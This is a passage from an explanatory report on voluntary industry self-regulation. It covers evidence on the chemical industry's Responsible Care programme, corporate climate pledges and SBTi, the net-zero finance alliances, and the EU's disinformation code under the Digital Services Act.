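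The researchers weighted emissions of 246 substances by toxicity, so that one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and its branch of the industry, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction. A firm's score was the average of its plants' scores, with larger plants counting for more.

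Larger firms, better-known firms and firms that concentrated on chemicals were more likely to be members in 1990. (King and Lenox measured how well known a firm was by asking business students whether they recognised its name or brands.) Firms with high emissions for their size and branch of the industry were also more likely to be members, as the theory of adverse selection predicts. But adverse selection didn't grow worse, because firms that joined or left later were much like those already in the programme.

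From 1990 to 1996, members' scores improved more slowly than those of similar non-members. The gap was statistically significant but small, about a ninth of the standard deviation of firms' yearly improvement.

King and Lenox then compared each firm with itself at other times, a method known as fixed effects, so that lasting differences between firms, such as an old factory or careful management, would not distort the result. The estimate for membership was still negative but no longer statistically significant. One reason is that this method can estimate the effect of membership only from firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. King and Lenox therefore advised caution about claiming that the programme had slowed its members' improvement, but they were more confident that it had not sped it up.

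They also compared the years before and after the programme began. In their firm-level estimates, non-members' yearly rate of reducing emissions rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by about 2. This difference remained significant with fixed effects. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing attention to the firms outside it. Non-members may also have had other reasons to start cleaning up then, or more cheap reductions left to make.

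Their method has other weaknesses. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were. The data also lacked good output figures, so King and Lenox estimated a plant's size in earlier years partly from a production ratio that plants reported themselves. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger argue that this ratio was close to useless, because a plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

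### Correcting for the choice to join

The ideal way to remove self-selection would be a lottery to decide which firms joined. A substitute is an instrumental variable, a factor that makes a firm more or less likely to join but has no other way of affecting the outcome. If plants whose owners were more likely to join because of that factor ended up with different pollution levels, the programme is the only available explanation.

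Gamper-Rabindran and Finger illustrate this with Dow Chemical. If local regulators press Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care costs Dow less, because it has to clean up that plant anyway. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana joins too, but the pressure in New Jersey doesn't directly change the Louisiana plant's emissions. The economists could therefore use the circumstances of a firm's other plants as instruments for a given plant's membership. For firms with only one plant, they needed other instruments, such as whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed. Such firms had presumably joined for the lobbying and other services, and acquired the code's obligations later.

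The method works only if the assumption behind the instrument holds. If Dow develops a cleaner process in New Jersey and installs it in Louisiana, the local pressure in New Jersey affects the Louisiana plant directly, and the method gives the wrong answer. Statistical tests can expose some bad instruments, but the two economists acknowledge that no test can prove an instrument is good.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, applied this method to 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to statistically equivalent plants outside the programme, and its pollution intensity, which adjusts for plant size, by 15.1%. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so members' plants did not necessarily become dirtier over time. At that rate,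 a 15.9% gap equals three to four years of reductions.

The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The economists' earlier draft covered 2,735 plants over the same years, and its main estimate for pollution intensity was not statistically significant, with a plausible range from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. In that draft, members' pollution intensity was about 20% higher than non-members' before correcting for self-selection and 3% to 5% higher afterwards, so most of the raw difference came from which firms had joined rather than from membership itself. The economists found no average reduction in pollution from membership in either version, and in the draft only about 1% of the observations of member plants showed a significant reduction due to the programme.

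### Fewer accidents, at least in the early years

The same two economists got a quite different result for accidents. Their companion study covered 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms, again from 1988 to 2001. They used regulatory pressure over pollution as an instrument, reasoning that it affects whether a firm joins but not whether a plant has an accident. Membership reduced accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69.3%. For accidents that involved the production process or a breach of the programme's codes, the reduction was 5.75 per 100 plants, or 85.9%.

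These effects are very large, but inconsistencies in the figures give reason to doubt their exact size. A fall of 2.99 that amounts to 69.3% implies that members would otherwise have had about 4.3 accidents per 100 plants a year. The figures for the narrower group of accidents imply 6.7, although a subset can't be more frequent than the total. The economists also tried propensity score matching, which pairs each member plant with a non-member that is similar on measured characteristics. This gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. Matching can't correct for unmeasured characteristics, so the smaller figure isn't necessarily the right one, but both methods point to fewer accidents. Even the smaller reduction would have avoided losses of about $180 million a year.

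The benefit may not have lasted. Li and colleagues estimated a similar model for 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents among members. They suggest that the programme may have helped only in its early years, when Bhopal was a fresh memory, or that other chemical companies may have caught up with members' safety practices. Such catching up would be a success of a kind, but a comparison of members with non-members can't detect it.

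### Did certification help?

The data in both studies by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger end in 2001, and King and Lenox's end in 1996. All three studies therefore describe the programme before certification became compulsory. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also limit their warning about self-regulation to programmes without independent checks. A defender of Responsible Care could fairly reply that the association recognised the weakness and fixed it.

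Researchers tested this with a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that members had 8 accidents per 1,000 plants a year before certification and 5 afterwards, while non-members, who never had to be certified, went from 7 to 6. Members' rate fell by 3 and non-members' by 1, so the estimated effect of certification is a reduction of 2. This assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without certification, which may be wrong if, say, a new law affected large companies more than small ones.

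Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, applied this approach to emissions from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, using instrumental variables to address self-selection. They found no statistically discernible average effect of certification, and the result held across a variety of models. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, did the same for accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years and also found no significant effect.

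The accident result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because serious accidents are rare. For their 2014 draft, which covered a somewhat larger set of plants, Li and colleagues counted 150 accidents in sixteen years, about 55 of them (three to four a year) at members' plants. With so few, certification could have prevented a good share of members' accidents without producing a difference that could be told apart from chance. Emissions are easier to study because every plant in the database reports them every year.

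Certification might also work in a way these comparisons miss. A firm that expects to fail an audit may resign from the association first. Members' average performance would then improve even if no plant changed its behaviour, and membership would become a more informative signal. In their draft, Li and colleagues dropped firms that were members in 2001 but not in 2005. This is sensible for measuring how audits affected the firms that stayed, but it leaves out this possibility.

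Still, better verification does not seem to have been enough. One plausible reason is that auditors checked management systems, while the codes still let companies choose their own targets. Another is that certification added outside auditors but no penalties. King and Lenox had concluded that self-regulation may need both "informed outsiders" and explicit sanctions.

### Why pollution and accidents might differ

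Before certification, membership seems to have reduced accidents but not pollution. No study has established why, and the difference may partly be an artefact of the methods. The two studies by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used different instrumental variables, and accidents are so rare that estimates of them vary widely. Estimating both effects for the same plants with the same instrumental variables would better test whether the difference is real.

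Li and colleagues suggest that safety requirements may be in every facility's own interest, so firms follow them with or without an auditor. This could explain why certification did not improve safety, but it doesn't explain why members once had fewer accidents than non-members, who presumably had just as strong an interest in safety. In 2014 Li and colleagues extended the idea, proposing that certification helps where a programme is failing, as with pollution, but not where it is already working, as with accidents. Their evidence that certification helps a failing programme came from an early draft of the emissions study, which had found that certification reduced pollution. The published version found no such effect, so that part of the proposal no longer has any support.

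Shared reputation is another possible explanation. An explosion makes the news and harms every chemical company, while routine emissions, most of them legal, seldom do. Firms trying to protect the industry's name would then press one another harder about accidents than about pollution. Barnett and King provide some indirect support in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*. They found that in the American chemical industry, the harm one firm's accident did to other firms increased after a major industry crisis and decreased after the industry set up its self-regulatory programme. This suggests that the programme protected members' shared reputation, at least among some audiences, during years when it was not reducing their pollution. As King and Lenox observe, a trade association can protect its members by influencing how people see a problem instead of working on it.

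### The industry's own claims

The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Overview* calls the programme the global chemical industry's "leading safety and sustainability initiative". It supports this claim by citing the third-party audits that companies must have to confirm that they have implemented the requirements. The audits make the programme stricter than it was in 1990, but they don't show that the requirements prevent harm. The two studies of certification found no sign that the requirements did so any better once the audits began. Those studies only run to 2010, so they do not cover the codes that the association approved in 2012.

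Comparing members' injury rates with those of all manufacturers would not show whether Responsible Care made members safer, because manufacturing includes foundries, sawmills and meatpacking plants, where people do much more dangerous work by hand. If members had 1 injury per 100 workers a year and all manufacturers had 3, members would look three times as safe. But if chemical companies outside the programme also had 1, membership would have made no difference, and if they had 0.8, members would be doing worse than comparable non-members. Ordinary injuries are also a poor guide to the risk of a disaster, because a plant can have few falls and cuts and still be badly prepared for a runaway chemical reaction.

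A record of steady improvement has a similar flaw. Between 1987 and 1996 the American chemical industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so members could truthfully have advertised large reductions while non-members were improving faster. A more useful study would compare members, year by year, with non-member chemical companies of similar size and type. Researchers need to know who the members were to do this. Li and colleagues repeatedly phoned and emailed the association to ask for its membership records for 2002 to 2004, the years just before certification, but it refused to provide them.

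## Following corporate climate pledges to their target dates

Corporate climate pledges usually name an amount and a date, so anyone with the figures can check whether a company kept its pledge. Responsible Care never gave its members measurable targets.

### How a net-zero pledge promises to tighten

In *Corporate net zero targets*, Dietz and Hastreiter (2026) followed 1,972 large companies, mostly in high-emitting industries. The number with a long-term net-zero pledge rose from 70 in 2019 to 1,236 in 2024. Nearly all of these pledges run to 2050, when most of the executives who signed them will have retired.

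Interim targets are meant to fix that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company emits 100 units a year in 2020 and must get down to 10 by 2050. If it cuts emissions in a straight line, by 3 units every year, it emits 1,650 in total. If it does nothing until 2030 and then cuts by 4.5 units every year, it emits 2,100, or 27% more. Both paths meet the 2050 target, but warming depends on total emissions, so a company can keep its promise and still do a good deal of avoidable harm.

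The rules behind the pledges can tighten too. The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), a charity, sets the best-known standard for corporate climate targets and checks companies' targets against it. Its procedures require it to review the standard every two to five years, according to SBTi's *Developing the Corporate Net-Zero Standard*.

A rising number of pledges is weak evidence that companies keep them. If 100 companies have a target for 2020, 30 of them quietly drop it and 60 others announce one for 2030, the count rises from 100 to 130, which looks like progress. A cohort study fixes its list of companies before the deadline, so it would still count the 30 that dropped their targets. This makes it a much stricter test of whether companies keep their pledges.

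### The targets that fell due in 2020

In their post *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, Lu, Kim and Jiang describe how they looked for the outcomes at 1,041 firms with emissions targets ending in 2020. The post describes the working paper. The final version appeared in *Nature Climate Change* in 2025, and its abstract, as reproduced by Lu (2025), gives the same totals.

| Outcome | Firms | Share |
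|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 | 61% |
| Failed | 88 | 8% |
| Disappeared | 320 | 31% |

"Disappeared" means that the researchers could find no information about the outcome in 2020 or later. One example is a target set by Finnair, Finland's national airline. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that in 2020, Finnair's financial statements did not mention its target for that year. By then the company had new targets of roughly halving its emissions by 2025 and reaching net zero by 2045.

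The cohort's failure rate was between 8%, if all 320 firms that reported no outcome met their targets, and 39%, if they all missed. The true rate is probably closer to 39%, since companies like to report good news, but some of the 320 may have reported nothing because they merged, changed how they measured emissions or replaced an old target with a stricter one.

Even on the pessimistic assumption, about three in five firms reported meeting their targets, which is more than a skeptic would expect. But the firms supplied these results themselves, and the results don't show that the targets caused the cuts. Firms chose their own targets, and many may have chosen ones they expected to meet anyway. The pandemic also reduced travel and production in 2020, so some firms probably met their targets by accident.

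The failures received little public attention. Lu and colleagues located sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 firms that missed their targets. In those reports, 26 firms acknowledged that they had not fully met the target, and only 16 said so in plain words such as "missing". None of the 88 issued a press release about the failure. The news media covered three of the firms, all of which had already admitted the failure in their own reports. No article covered a target that had disappeared.

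The press rarely reported whether companies met or missed their targets. The researchers found only 14 news articles about the outcomes at the 633 successful firms, so the press was, if anything, slightly more likely to report a failure than a success. New targets, by contrast, get wide coverage, and the agencies that rate companies on environmental conduct treat them as good news.

Lu and colleagues also found no significant change in share prices or trading volumes when firms missed their targets. Nor did they find a significant decline in the firms' environmental scores or the tone of their media coverage, or a significant increase in shareholder proposals. With only 88 such firms in the sample, they could have failed to detect a small penalty, but probably not a large one.

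This is a bad result for anyone relying on reputation to enforce a voluntary promise. A firm benefits when it announces a target and faces little or no penalty if it later misses, so a sensible firm would announce ambitious targets. Failures seemed to attract attention only when firms were honest about them.

### What happens before a deadline

Most net-zero pledges are decades from their target dates, so nobody can yet check whether companies met them, as Lu and colleagues did for the 2020 targets. Dietz and Hastreiter studied whether companies' emissions change course in the first years after a pledge. They compared companies that had made a pledge with similar companies that had not, before and after the pledge, using emissions data for about 1,600 firms from 2015 to 2023 and more careful figures for about 200.

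They found little evidence of large or immediate emissions cuts. The estimates generally pointed to lower emissions among adopters but were too imprecise to rule out no effect. Adopters improved on some of the more demanding management practices, often starting shortly before they announced the pledge. Companies without pledges caught up on basic practices.

Companies that already managed their emissions well were more likely to make a pledge. King and Lenox found the opposite when Responsible Care began, with the dirtier firms joining. A pledge may therefore reflect a change already under way in the company. Dietz and Hastreiter also point out that waiting can be reasonable, since a company may not want to rebuild its factories before it knows which technologies will become cheap or whether governments will stay committed. Outsiders cannot distinguish a company that is waiting for better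 information from one that never intended to keep its pledge.

### Removing companies that missed a deadline

SBTi has named companies that fell behind, which the market did not do for the 2020 targets. A company that publicly committed to setting a target had 24 months to submit one for approval. Until early 2023, SBTi silently deleted companies that missed the deadline from its public list. It then began marking them "commitment removed". S&P Global reported that 121 companies, including Amazon, had been marked this way by 7 August 2023. Smithfield Foods, a pork producer among the 121, said that new requirements for agriculture, introduced in September 2022, had made the deadline impossible to meet.

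The larger removal came in March 2024. SBTi had run a campaign from June 2019 to October 2021 to recruit companies to its strictest temperature goal, limiting global warming to 1.5°C. SBTi's *Final campaign evaluation report published, including commitments removed* (2024) states that 1,045 companies joined. Of the 590 that had made net-zero pledges, 239 (two in five) submitted no plan in time, according to Bloomberg. They included Microsoft, Procter & Gamble, Unilever and Walmart.

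According to edie's *Hundreds of businesses drop net-zero commitments due to Scope 3 challenges*, many of the 239 companies blamed scope 3 emissions. Scope 1 is what a company emits itself, scope 2 comes from generating the electricity and heat it buys, and scope 3 is everything else in its chain of suppliers and customers, such as the exhaust from cars a manufacturer has sold. Scope 3 is often the largest part and the one a company controls least.

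Companies could lose SBTi's recognition and still keep their climate goals. In *On Science Based Targets Initiative's removal of net zero commitment* (2024), Microsoft wrote that its aim of becoming carbon negative by 2030 had not changed and that SBTi still approved its near-term target. SBTi's *Statement on the end of the Commitment Compliance Policy grace period* also invited companies to submit targets whatever their status. But Trellis' *After their net-zero pledges expired, most companies set a course without SBTi* found that only 17 of the 239 companies had since had net-zero targets approved.

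The removals were a real sanction and made news, but they punished companies for failing to submit a plan. A company that submitted one on time and then ignored it was safe from removal, because SBTi did not yet check whether companies' emissions were falling.

### The revised standard

The new version of the standard changes that. SBTi published two drafts in 2025 and the final text on 11 June 2026. The new version takes effect on 1 February 2027, but companies can use the old one until the end of 2027. *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0* (Hans and Mooldijk, 2026) compares the two versions for NewClimate Institute, a research organisation that often criticises corporate climate claims. The table draws on that comparison and on the text of SBTi's *Corporate Net-Zero Standard V2.0* (2026).

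| | Old version | New version | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net-zero target | Required | Optional | Looser |
| Separate electricity target | 100% renewable by 2030 | Growing share of low-carbon power, or steadily falling emissions | Looser |
| Scope 3 | Target required if above 40% of emissions | Target required for larger companies, with more methods and exclusions | Mixed |
| Transition plan | Not required | Required, with approval at the top of the company | Stricter |
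| Progress | No check | Assessment every five years, with independent assurance for larger companies | Stricter |
| Carbon removal before net zero | Not required | Larger companies must support some from 2035 | Stricter |

The first row looks worse than it is, because the new text replaces two older ones, one of which already let companies set near-term targets without aiming for net zero. Many did so. SBTi counts over 11,000 companies with approved targets of some kind, while *The new SBTi Net Zero Standard raises the floor* (Hans, 2026) reports more than 2,600 approved net-zero targets.

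More importantly, companies now pursue their targets on a "best-efforts" basis. ESG Today's *SBTi Releases Finalized New Corporate Net Zero Standard* explains that a company can miss its targets and still comply, as long as it has used the means available and is open about the obstacles. A company that falls behind must cut faster in the next five-year cycle. In the example above, the company that did nothing until 2030 would have to cut at the faster rate of 4.5 units a year, but it would not have to compensate for the extra emissions from the decade in which it did nothing. SBTi recommends buying carbon removals after a missed target but doesn't require it.

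Whether this is a retreat depends on SBTi's assurance manual, which SBTi had not published when the standard appeared. SBTi says the manual will contain minimum progress criteria that companies must meet before they can set new targets. If the criteria are demanding, a company could lose its place in the scheme for failing to cut emissions, which would be a heavier sanction than any in the old system. If they are lax, a company could miss one target after another and stay in the scheme.

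The final version leaves out an expensive requirement that was in an earlier draft. Most companies that claim to run on renewable electricity match their use over a year, so they can buy certificates for solar power generated at noon and use electricity from a gas plant at night. The earlier draft would have made large users gradually match their use hour by hour, beginning by 2030. The final version only requires them to report how much of their use they match hourly, and those that match at least half can apply for extra recognition. Hans and Mooldijk call this a missed opportunity, because hourly matching would push companies to pay for clean power at the hours when it is scarce.

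Overall, verification tightened while several requirements loosened. This resembles the Canadian mining programme, where members strengthened the cheap parts of their code and weakened the costly ones, although independent assurance also costs money. Hans and Mooldijk worry most about the number of permitted methods. Under the old standard, SBTi approved the targets of both H&M and Shein, an ultra-fast fashion company, though they consider the two strategies very different in quality. They expect approval to be an even weaker sign of quality when companies have more methods to choose from.

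### The rise and fall of the finance alliances

Banks and investors made their climate pledges together, and their alliances came apart much faster than the companies' individual targets.

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in April 2021 with 43 banks and United Nations backing. Members promised that the emissions they financed, for instance through loans to oil companies and airlines, would reach net zero by 2050. They had 18 months to set targets for 2030 or sooner. Membership peaked at nearly 150 banks.

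For three years the alliance developed much as incrementalists would hope. In March 2024 its members strengthened the guidelines so that targets would also cover capital markets business, where a bank helps a client sell shares or bonds without lending it money. Closing this gap was costly because big banks raise a lot of money for fossil fuel companies that way.

Goldman Sachs left the alliance in December 2024, a month after Donald Trump won the presidential election. The other five of the six largest American banks followed within about five weeks, with JPMorgan Chase the last to go in January 2025. Large Canadian and Japanese banks left over the next few months. In April 2025 the remaining members voted to drop the requirement that their targets follow a path to 1.5°C and to allow a goal of well below 2°C. HSBC still left in July, and Barclays and UBS left in August. The alliance then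 suspended its activities and closed on 3 October 2025 after a vote of its members.

The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative was the equivalent for firms that invest other people's money. Vanguard, one of the largest, left in December 2022. BlackRock, the largest, left in January 2025, and a few days later the initiative suspended its activities and took down its list of signatories. That October it published a new commitment text that dropped the reference to net zero by 2050.

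### Why the banks left

American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they supply. Republican state officials argued that the alliances broke this rule, because banks that jointly promise to shrink the emissions they finance are in effect agreeing to lend less to coal and oil companies. The alliance answered that each bank set its own targets and made its own lending decisions. In October 2022, nineteen state attorneys general demanded documents about the alliance from the six largest American banks. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, accusing them of using their shareholdings to hold down coal production, and in August 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed. No court had found the banking alliance unlawful by the time it closed.

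The legal fear was at least partly genuine. A similar alliance of insurers, which began in 2021, started losing members in the spring of 2023, when Joe Biden was president. Munich Re left first and cited antitrust risk. AXA and Allianz left soon after 23 state attorneys general wrote to the members. So allegations of this kind could empty an alliance without a change of government in Washington.

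The six American banks, though, stayed in the banking alliance for two years after receiving the demands for documents, then all left within weeks of each other after the election. The law on agreements between competitors was the same in January 2025 as it had been a year earlier, but different people would be enforcing it, and the new government was likely to treat a bank with a climate pledge differently. Politics made the legal risk worse, and it is hard to say how much effect either would have had alone.

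Neither explains the April 2025 vote to weaken the 1.5°C goal well. Competitors who agree to aim for 2°C have still made an agreement, so the change did little for anyone's legal position. Cost and feasibility explain it better. A bank can only meet a 1.5°C target if its borrowers cut their emissions fast enough, and most were not doing so. By 2025 the 2030 targets were also close enough to affect which loans a bank could make. The same concerns would have given banks based outside the United States a reason to leave, although many of those that left also did a lot of business in the country.

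Cost can't be the whole explanation either, since a bank saves very little by leaving an alliance if it keeps its own targets. Several banks said they would keep theirs, including Barclays and HSBC, which restated their aim of reaching net zero by 2050 when they left. But Wells Fargo dropped its 2050 goal for financed emissions and its 2030 targets for particular industries within months of leaving.

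Most likely, then, legal and political pressure made membership dangerous just as the promises were becoming expensive, and membership brought too little benefit to be worth defending. In the threat-of-regulation model, firms loosen a code when the government stops threatening to legislate. The model doesn't account for officials threatening to punish firms for having a code at all, as happened to the banks.

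### What survived

Corporate climate pledges have held up better than the collapse of the alliances suggests. Net Zero Tracker's *Companies are not ditching net zero* (2024) lists some prominent retreats, including Shell dropping its 2035 target and BP dropping its plan to cut oil and gas output by 2030. But it argues that companies were mostly withdrawing claims that they were already "carbon neutral", which they could not support, and that this was an improvement. *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (2025) found that the number of net-zero targets was still growing and called rollbacks "the exception". SBTi reports that record numbers of companies submitted targets for approval in 2024 and 2025.

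These figures count pledges, so they have the weakness described earlier, but they do rule out a general rush to abandon pledges. Similarly, a bank that restates its 2050 goal as it leaves has shown only that the goal is easy to restate. Its 2030 targets will be a better test.

The banking alliance has ended, but its guidance on setting targets remains public, and any bank can use it without joining a group. This removes most of the antitrust problem, but it also removes the only sanction, which was loss of membership.

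Voluntary climate codes have most clearly become law in the area of disclosure. In 2017 a task force set up by the world's financial regulators published voluntary recommendations on how companies should report climate risks. From April 2022 Britain required its largest companies to report along those lines. California went further with a 2023 law that requires companies to report their emissions if they do business in the state and have revenue above $1 billion. They must use the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a voluntary accounting method from 2001 and the source of the three scopes. California set 10 August 2026 as the deadline for the first reports. In November 2025 a federal appeals court blocked a companion law on climate risk while it considered a challenge from business groups.

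All these laws made climate reporting compulsory, but not emissions reductions. A 2024 European Union law went further by requiring large companies to adopt a plan for aligning their business with the 1.5°C goal. In December 2025, EU legislators agreed to delete that requirement before it had ever applied. They also limited compulsory sustainability reporting to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover, which exempted most of the companies that the original reporting rules would have covered. Binding rules can therefore be weakened too, although in this case it took a public vote.

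Lu and colleagues had hoped that American regulators would require companies to disclose their emissions targets and annual progress, which would close the gap their study exposed. The Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a climate disclosure rule in March 2024 that covered targets likely to matter to investors. It suspended the rule a month later, when opponents sued, and stopped defending it in court in March 2025. The rule has never taken effect, so no federal climate rule requires American companies to report what happened to their 2030 targets.

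## Repeated monitoring of online platform codes in Europe

The studies of climate pledges checked each promise once, when it fell due. In Europe, outsiders have repeatedly checked how online platforms carry out two voluntary codes, one on disinformation and one on hate speech. Repeated checks can reveal a decline that a single check would miss. The European Union eventually attached both codes to a binding law, the Digital Services Act, which it adopted in October 2022. The act requires very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess and reduce "systemic risks" such as harm to elections.

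### The first disinformation code

In 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, brought together platforms and advertising associations to draft a Code of Practice on Disinformation. Disinformation here means false or misleading information that people spread to make money or to deceive, and that may harm the public. Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed that October, Microsoft in 2019 and TikTok in 2020. The code had 15 commitments, and each signatory chose which to accept.

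The European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2020) credited the code with some changes. Before the 2019 European elections, the main platforms began labelling political ads in the EU and listing them in public ad libraries, so outsiders could see who was buying them and how much they spent. *Cracking the Code* (Colliver, 2020), an independent evaluation, also found the clearest progress in political advertising.

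But platforms applied the code unevenly and mostly reported figures for the whole EU or the world, so nobody could tell whether a policy worked in a particular country or language. Important terms had no agreed meaning. The platforms had promised to develop a definition of "issue-based advertising" (ads about subjects like health or the economy), but only Facebook did. The code also barely covered some common forms of manipulation, such as buying fake followers and likes.

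Verification and sanctions were the weakest parts. The signatories had promised to choose an independent organisation to review their annual reports but never engaged one, which the European Commission called a breach of the code. The only sanction was expulsion, which depended on the companies' willingness to throw out a peer.

Companies outside the code caused a further problem. Europe's media regulators, who helped with the monitoring, warned that people spreading disinformation could move to platforms that had not signed. Early in the pandemic, conspiracy videos about the coronavirus surged on TikTok, which didn't join until June 2020. The regulators recommended a legal backstop. When the assessment came out, Věra Jourová, the commissioner responsible, said that "the time has come to go beyond self-regulatory measures", according to EU Neighbours South.

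### A longer code, with a law on the way

The European Commission proposed the Digital Services Act in 2020. In its guidance on strengthening the code, the Commission asked for more specific commitments, common indicators, reports every six months from the riskiest large services, and a permanent task force to keep the code up to date (European Commission, 2021). It also said signatories should not, in principle, opt out of commitments relevant to their services, and should explain publicly if they did. The companies and a broader group of new signatories presented the revised code in June 2022.

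| | 2018 version | 2022 version |
|---|---|---|
| Content | 15 commitments | 44 commitments and 128 specific measures |
| First signatories | 9 companies and trade associations | 34, including fact-checkers and campaign groups |
| Indicators | No common set | Common indicators for each service, and a promise to develop indicators of the code's overall effect |
| Reporting | Yearly, with few figures for individual countries | Every six months for the largest platforms, with figures for individual countries |
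| Oversight | An independent reviewer, promised but never engaged | A task force chaired by the Commission, and a public website showing what each signatory does |
| Choice of commitments | Up to each signatory | Up to each signatory |

The code therefore tightened in its requirements, coverage and reporting four months before the EU adopted the law, but the companies were under pressure. According to the guidance, joining would help large platforms prepare for their coming legal duties. This fits the threat-of-regulation model, in which firms accept stricter terms while legislation is advancing.

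The indicators were a clear improvement, but most of them measure platforms' activity. The number of ads a platform removed, for example, doesn't show whether its users saw less disinformation. The code's "structural indicators" are supposed to fill this gap, for instance by tracking what a representative sample of people read online. The signatories published a first set, but *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice* (Hermanns, 2025) reports that in February 2025 the Commission and national regulators were still calling on them to implement these indicators. More than six years after the first code, regulators and platforms still had no settled way to tell whether the code reduced disinformation.

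Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* cites two reviews from 2024, one academic and one by a network of fact-checkers, which both found that platforms had only partly carried out their commitments.

### Fewer promises under an unchanged text

Twitter, now called X, left the code in 2023, the year after Elon Musk bought the company. The other large platforms stayed. In October 2024 the signatories asked the Commission and the national regulators to recognise their code under the Digital Services Act. The platforms then submitted new lists of the commitments they would accept, which the Commission published on 22 January 2025.

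Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit that has been a signatory since 2023 and favours strong enforcement, compared the new lists with those from 2022. It counted 132 measures that a platform could sign up to. The average number accepted across eleven services fell by 31%, from 76.8 to 52.8. The table totals its figures by company.

| Company | Measures accepted in 2022 | Measures accepted in 2025 | Change | Fact-checking |
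|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (3 services) | 223 | 101 | −55% | Dropped entirely |
| TikTok (1 service) | 114 | 72 | −37% | Partly kept, if similar platforms do the same |
| Google (3 services) | 216 | 155 | −28% | Dropped entirely |
| Meta (4 services) | 292 | 253 | −13% | Mostly kept, subject to review |

Microsoft accounts for nearly half of the measures dropped. The 31% figure is only a rough guide to how much the companies gave up, because it counts a promise to fund fact-checkers the same as a promise to attend meetings. It also excludes X, which had dropped all of its commitments.

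Fact-checking measures fell most, by 64%. Google said they were neither "relevant, pertinent, nor practicable" for Search and YouTube. This wording closely follows the code's exit clause, which lets signatories drop measures that "cease to be relevant, pertinent and practicable". Google added that it offered users other tools for judging accuracy, but did not name them in its list of commitments.

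LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, argued that the fact-checking measures were out of proportion to its risk. Democracy Reporting International points out that LinkedIn's risk assessment from the previous year rated election misinformation a high risk and listed work with outside fact-checkers among the company's measures to reduce it. LinkedIn may therefore have kept using fact-checkers after it stopped promising to.

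Meta, which had announced on 7 January that it was ending fact-checking in the United States, kept most of these measures for Facebook and Instagram but said it would keep assessing whether they applied. According to Agence Europe's *Major platforms scale back their fact-checking commitments under European Code of Practice*, TikTok was prepared to carry out some of them "provided that other signatories providing similar services do the same". This condition resembles a minimum participation rule, but the code would go ahead without TikTok, and TikTok could drop the measures as soon as a competitor did.

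Google, Microsoft and TikTok dropped every measure on political advertising, saying they do not allow it. Google had announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political ads in the EU because a new regulation, due to take effect in October 2025, defined them too broadly to identify reliably. A platform with a ban still has to decide which ads are political, and advertisers can try to get around the ban. Democracy Reporting International found that political actors had done this on TikTok during the Romanian elections. TikTok said it would still try to publish enforcement figures.

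All of the platforms dropped the commitment to develop and fund an independent body to vet researchers seeking access to sensitive data. The Digital Services Act has its own rules on giving researchers data, which partly replaced this commitment, but it did not replace the vetting body, which an EU-backed group had already begun work on.

Comparing the texts of the code would not reveal any of this. According to *The Code*, the signatories' own account of the Code of Conduct on Disinformation, the text stayed the same as in 2022 except for technical amendments and minimal changes to the preamble. The code still lists 128 measures. When each firm chooses which parts of a code to accept, researchers have to track those choices as well as the wording.

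### What recognition under the law changes

The Commission and the board of national regulators approved the code on 13 February 2025. It became a Code of Conduct under the Digital Services Act on 1 July 2025.

From that date, independent auditors must check once a year whether each very large platform has kept the commitments it accepted. If they find a failing, the platform has a month to act on their recommendations and report back. The code is now also a benchmark for the act's general duty to reduce systemic risks. The act doesn't specify what a platform must do about disinformation, so regulators can use the code's measures as examples of adequate precautions. This arrangement is close to the enforced self-regulation in the middle of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid.

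Joining the code remains voluntary, and signatories still choose their commitments and may withdraw. However, a large platform outside the code must still show that it deals with the risks. In Jahangir (2025), *The EU’s Code of Practice on Disinformation is Now Part of the Digital Services Act*, Stephan Mündges of the European Fact-Checking Standards Network says that if Meta replaced fact-checkers in Europe with Community Notes, in which users write corrections to one another's posts, it would have to demonstrate that the notes work.

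Mündges also sees "wiggle room" in the audits, because platforms supply the benchmarks against which auditors judge them. For example, a platform that had promised to help users recognise false information would pass if its benchmark were that a help page exists, but might fail if the benchmark were that a certain share of users see a warning before they share a false story.

Platforms filed their first reports under the new arrangement in March 2026. The European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026) lists Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok among those reporting on July to December 2025. The reports describe changes to policies and tools and have chapters on elections and the war in Ukraine. Because the companies wrote the reports themselves, the reports are not a substitute for the audits. They can still be useful to outsiders, since earlier reports under the code were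 the only source of figures on how many researchers had asked platforms for data under the Digital Services Act and how many requests the platforms had refused.

### Testing the hate-speech code

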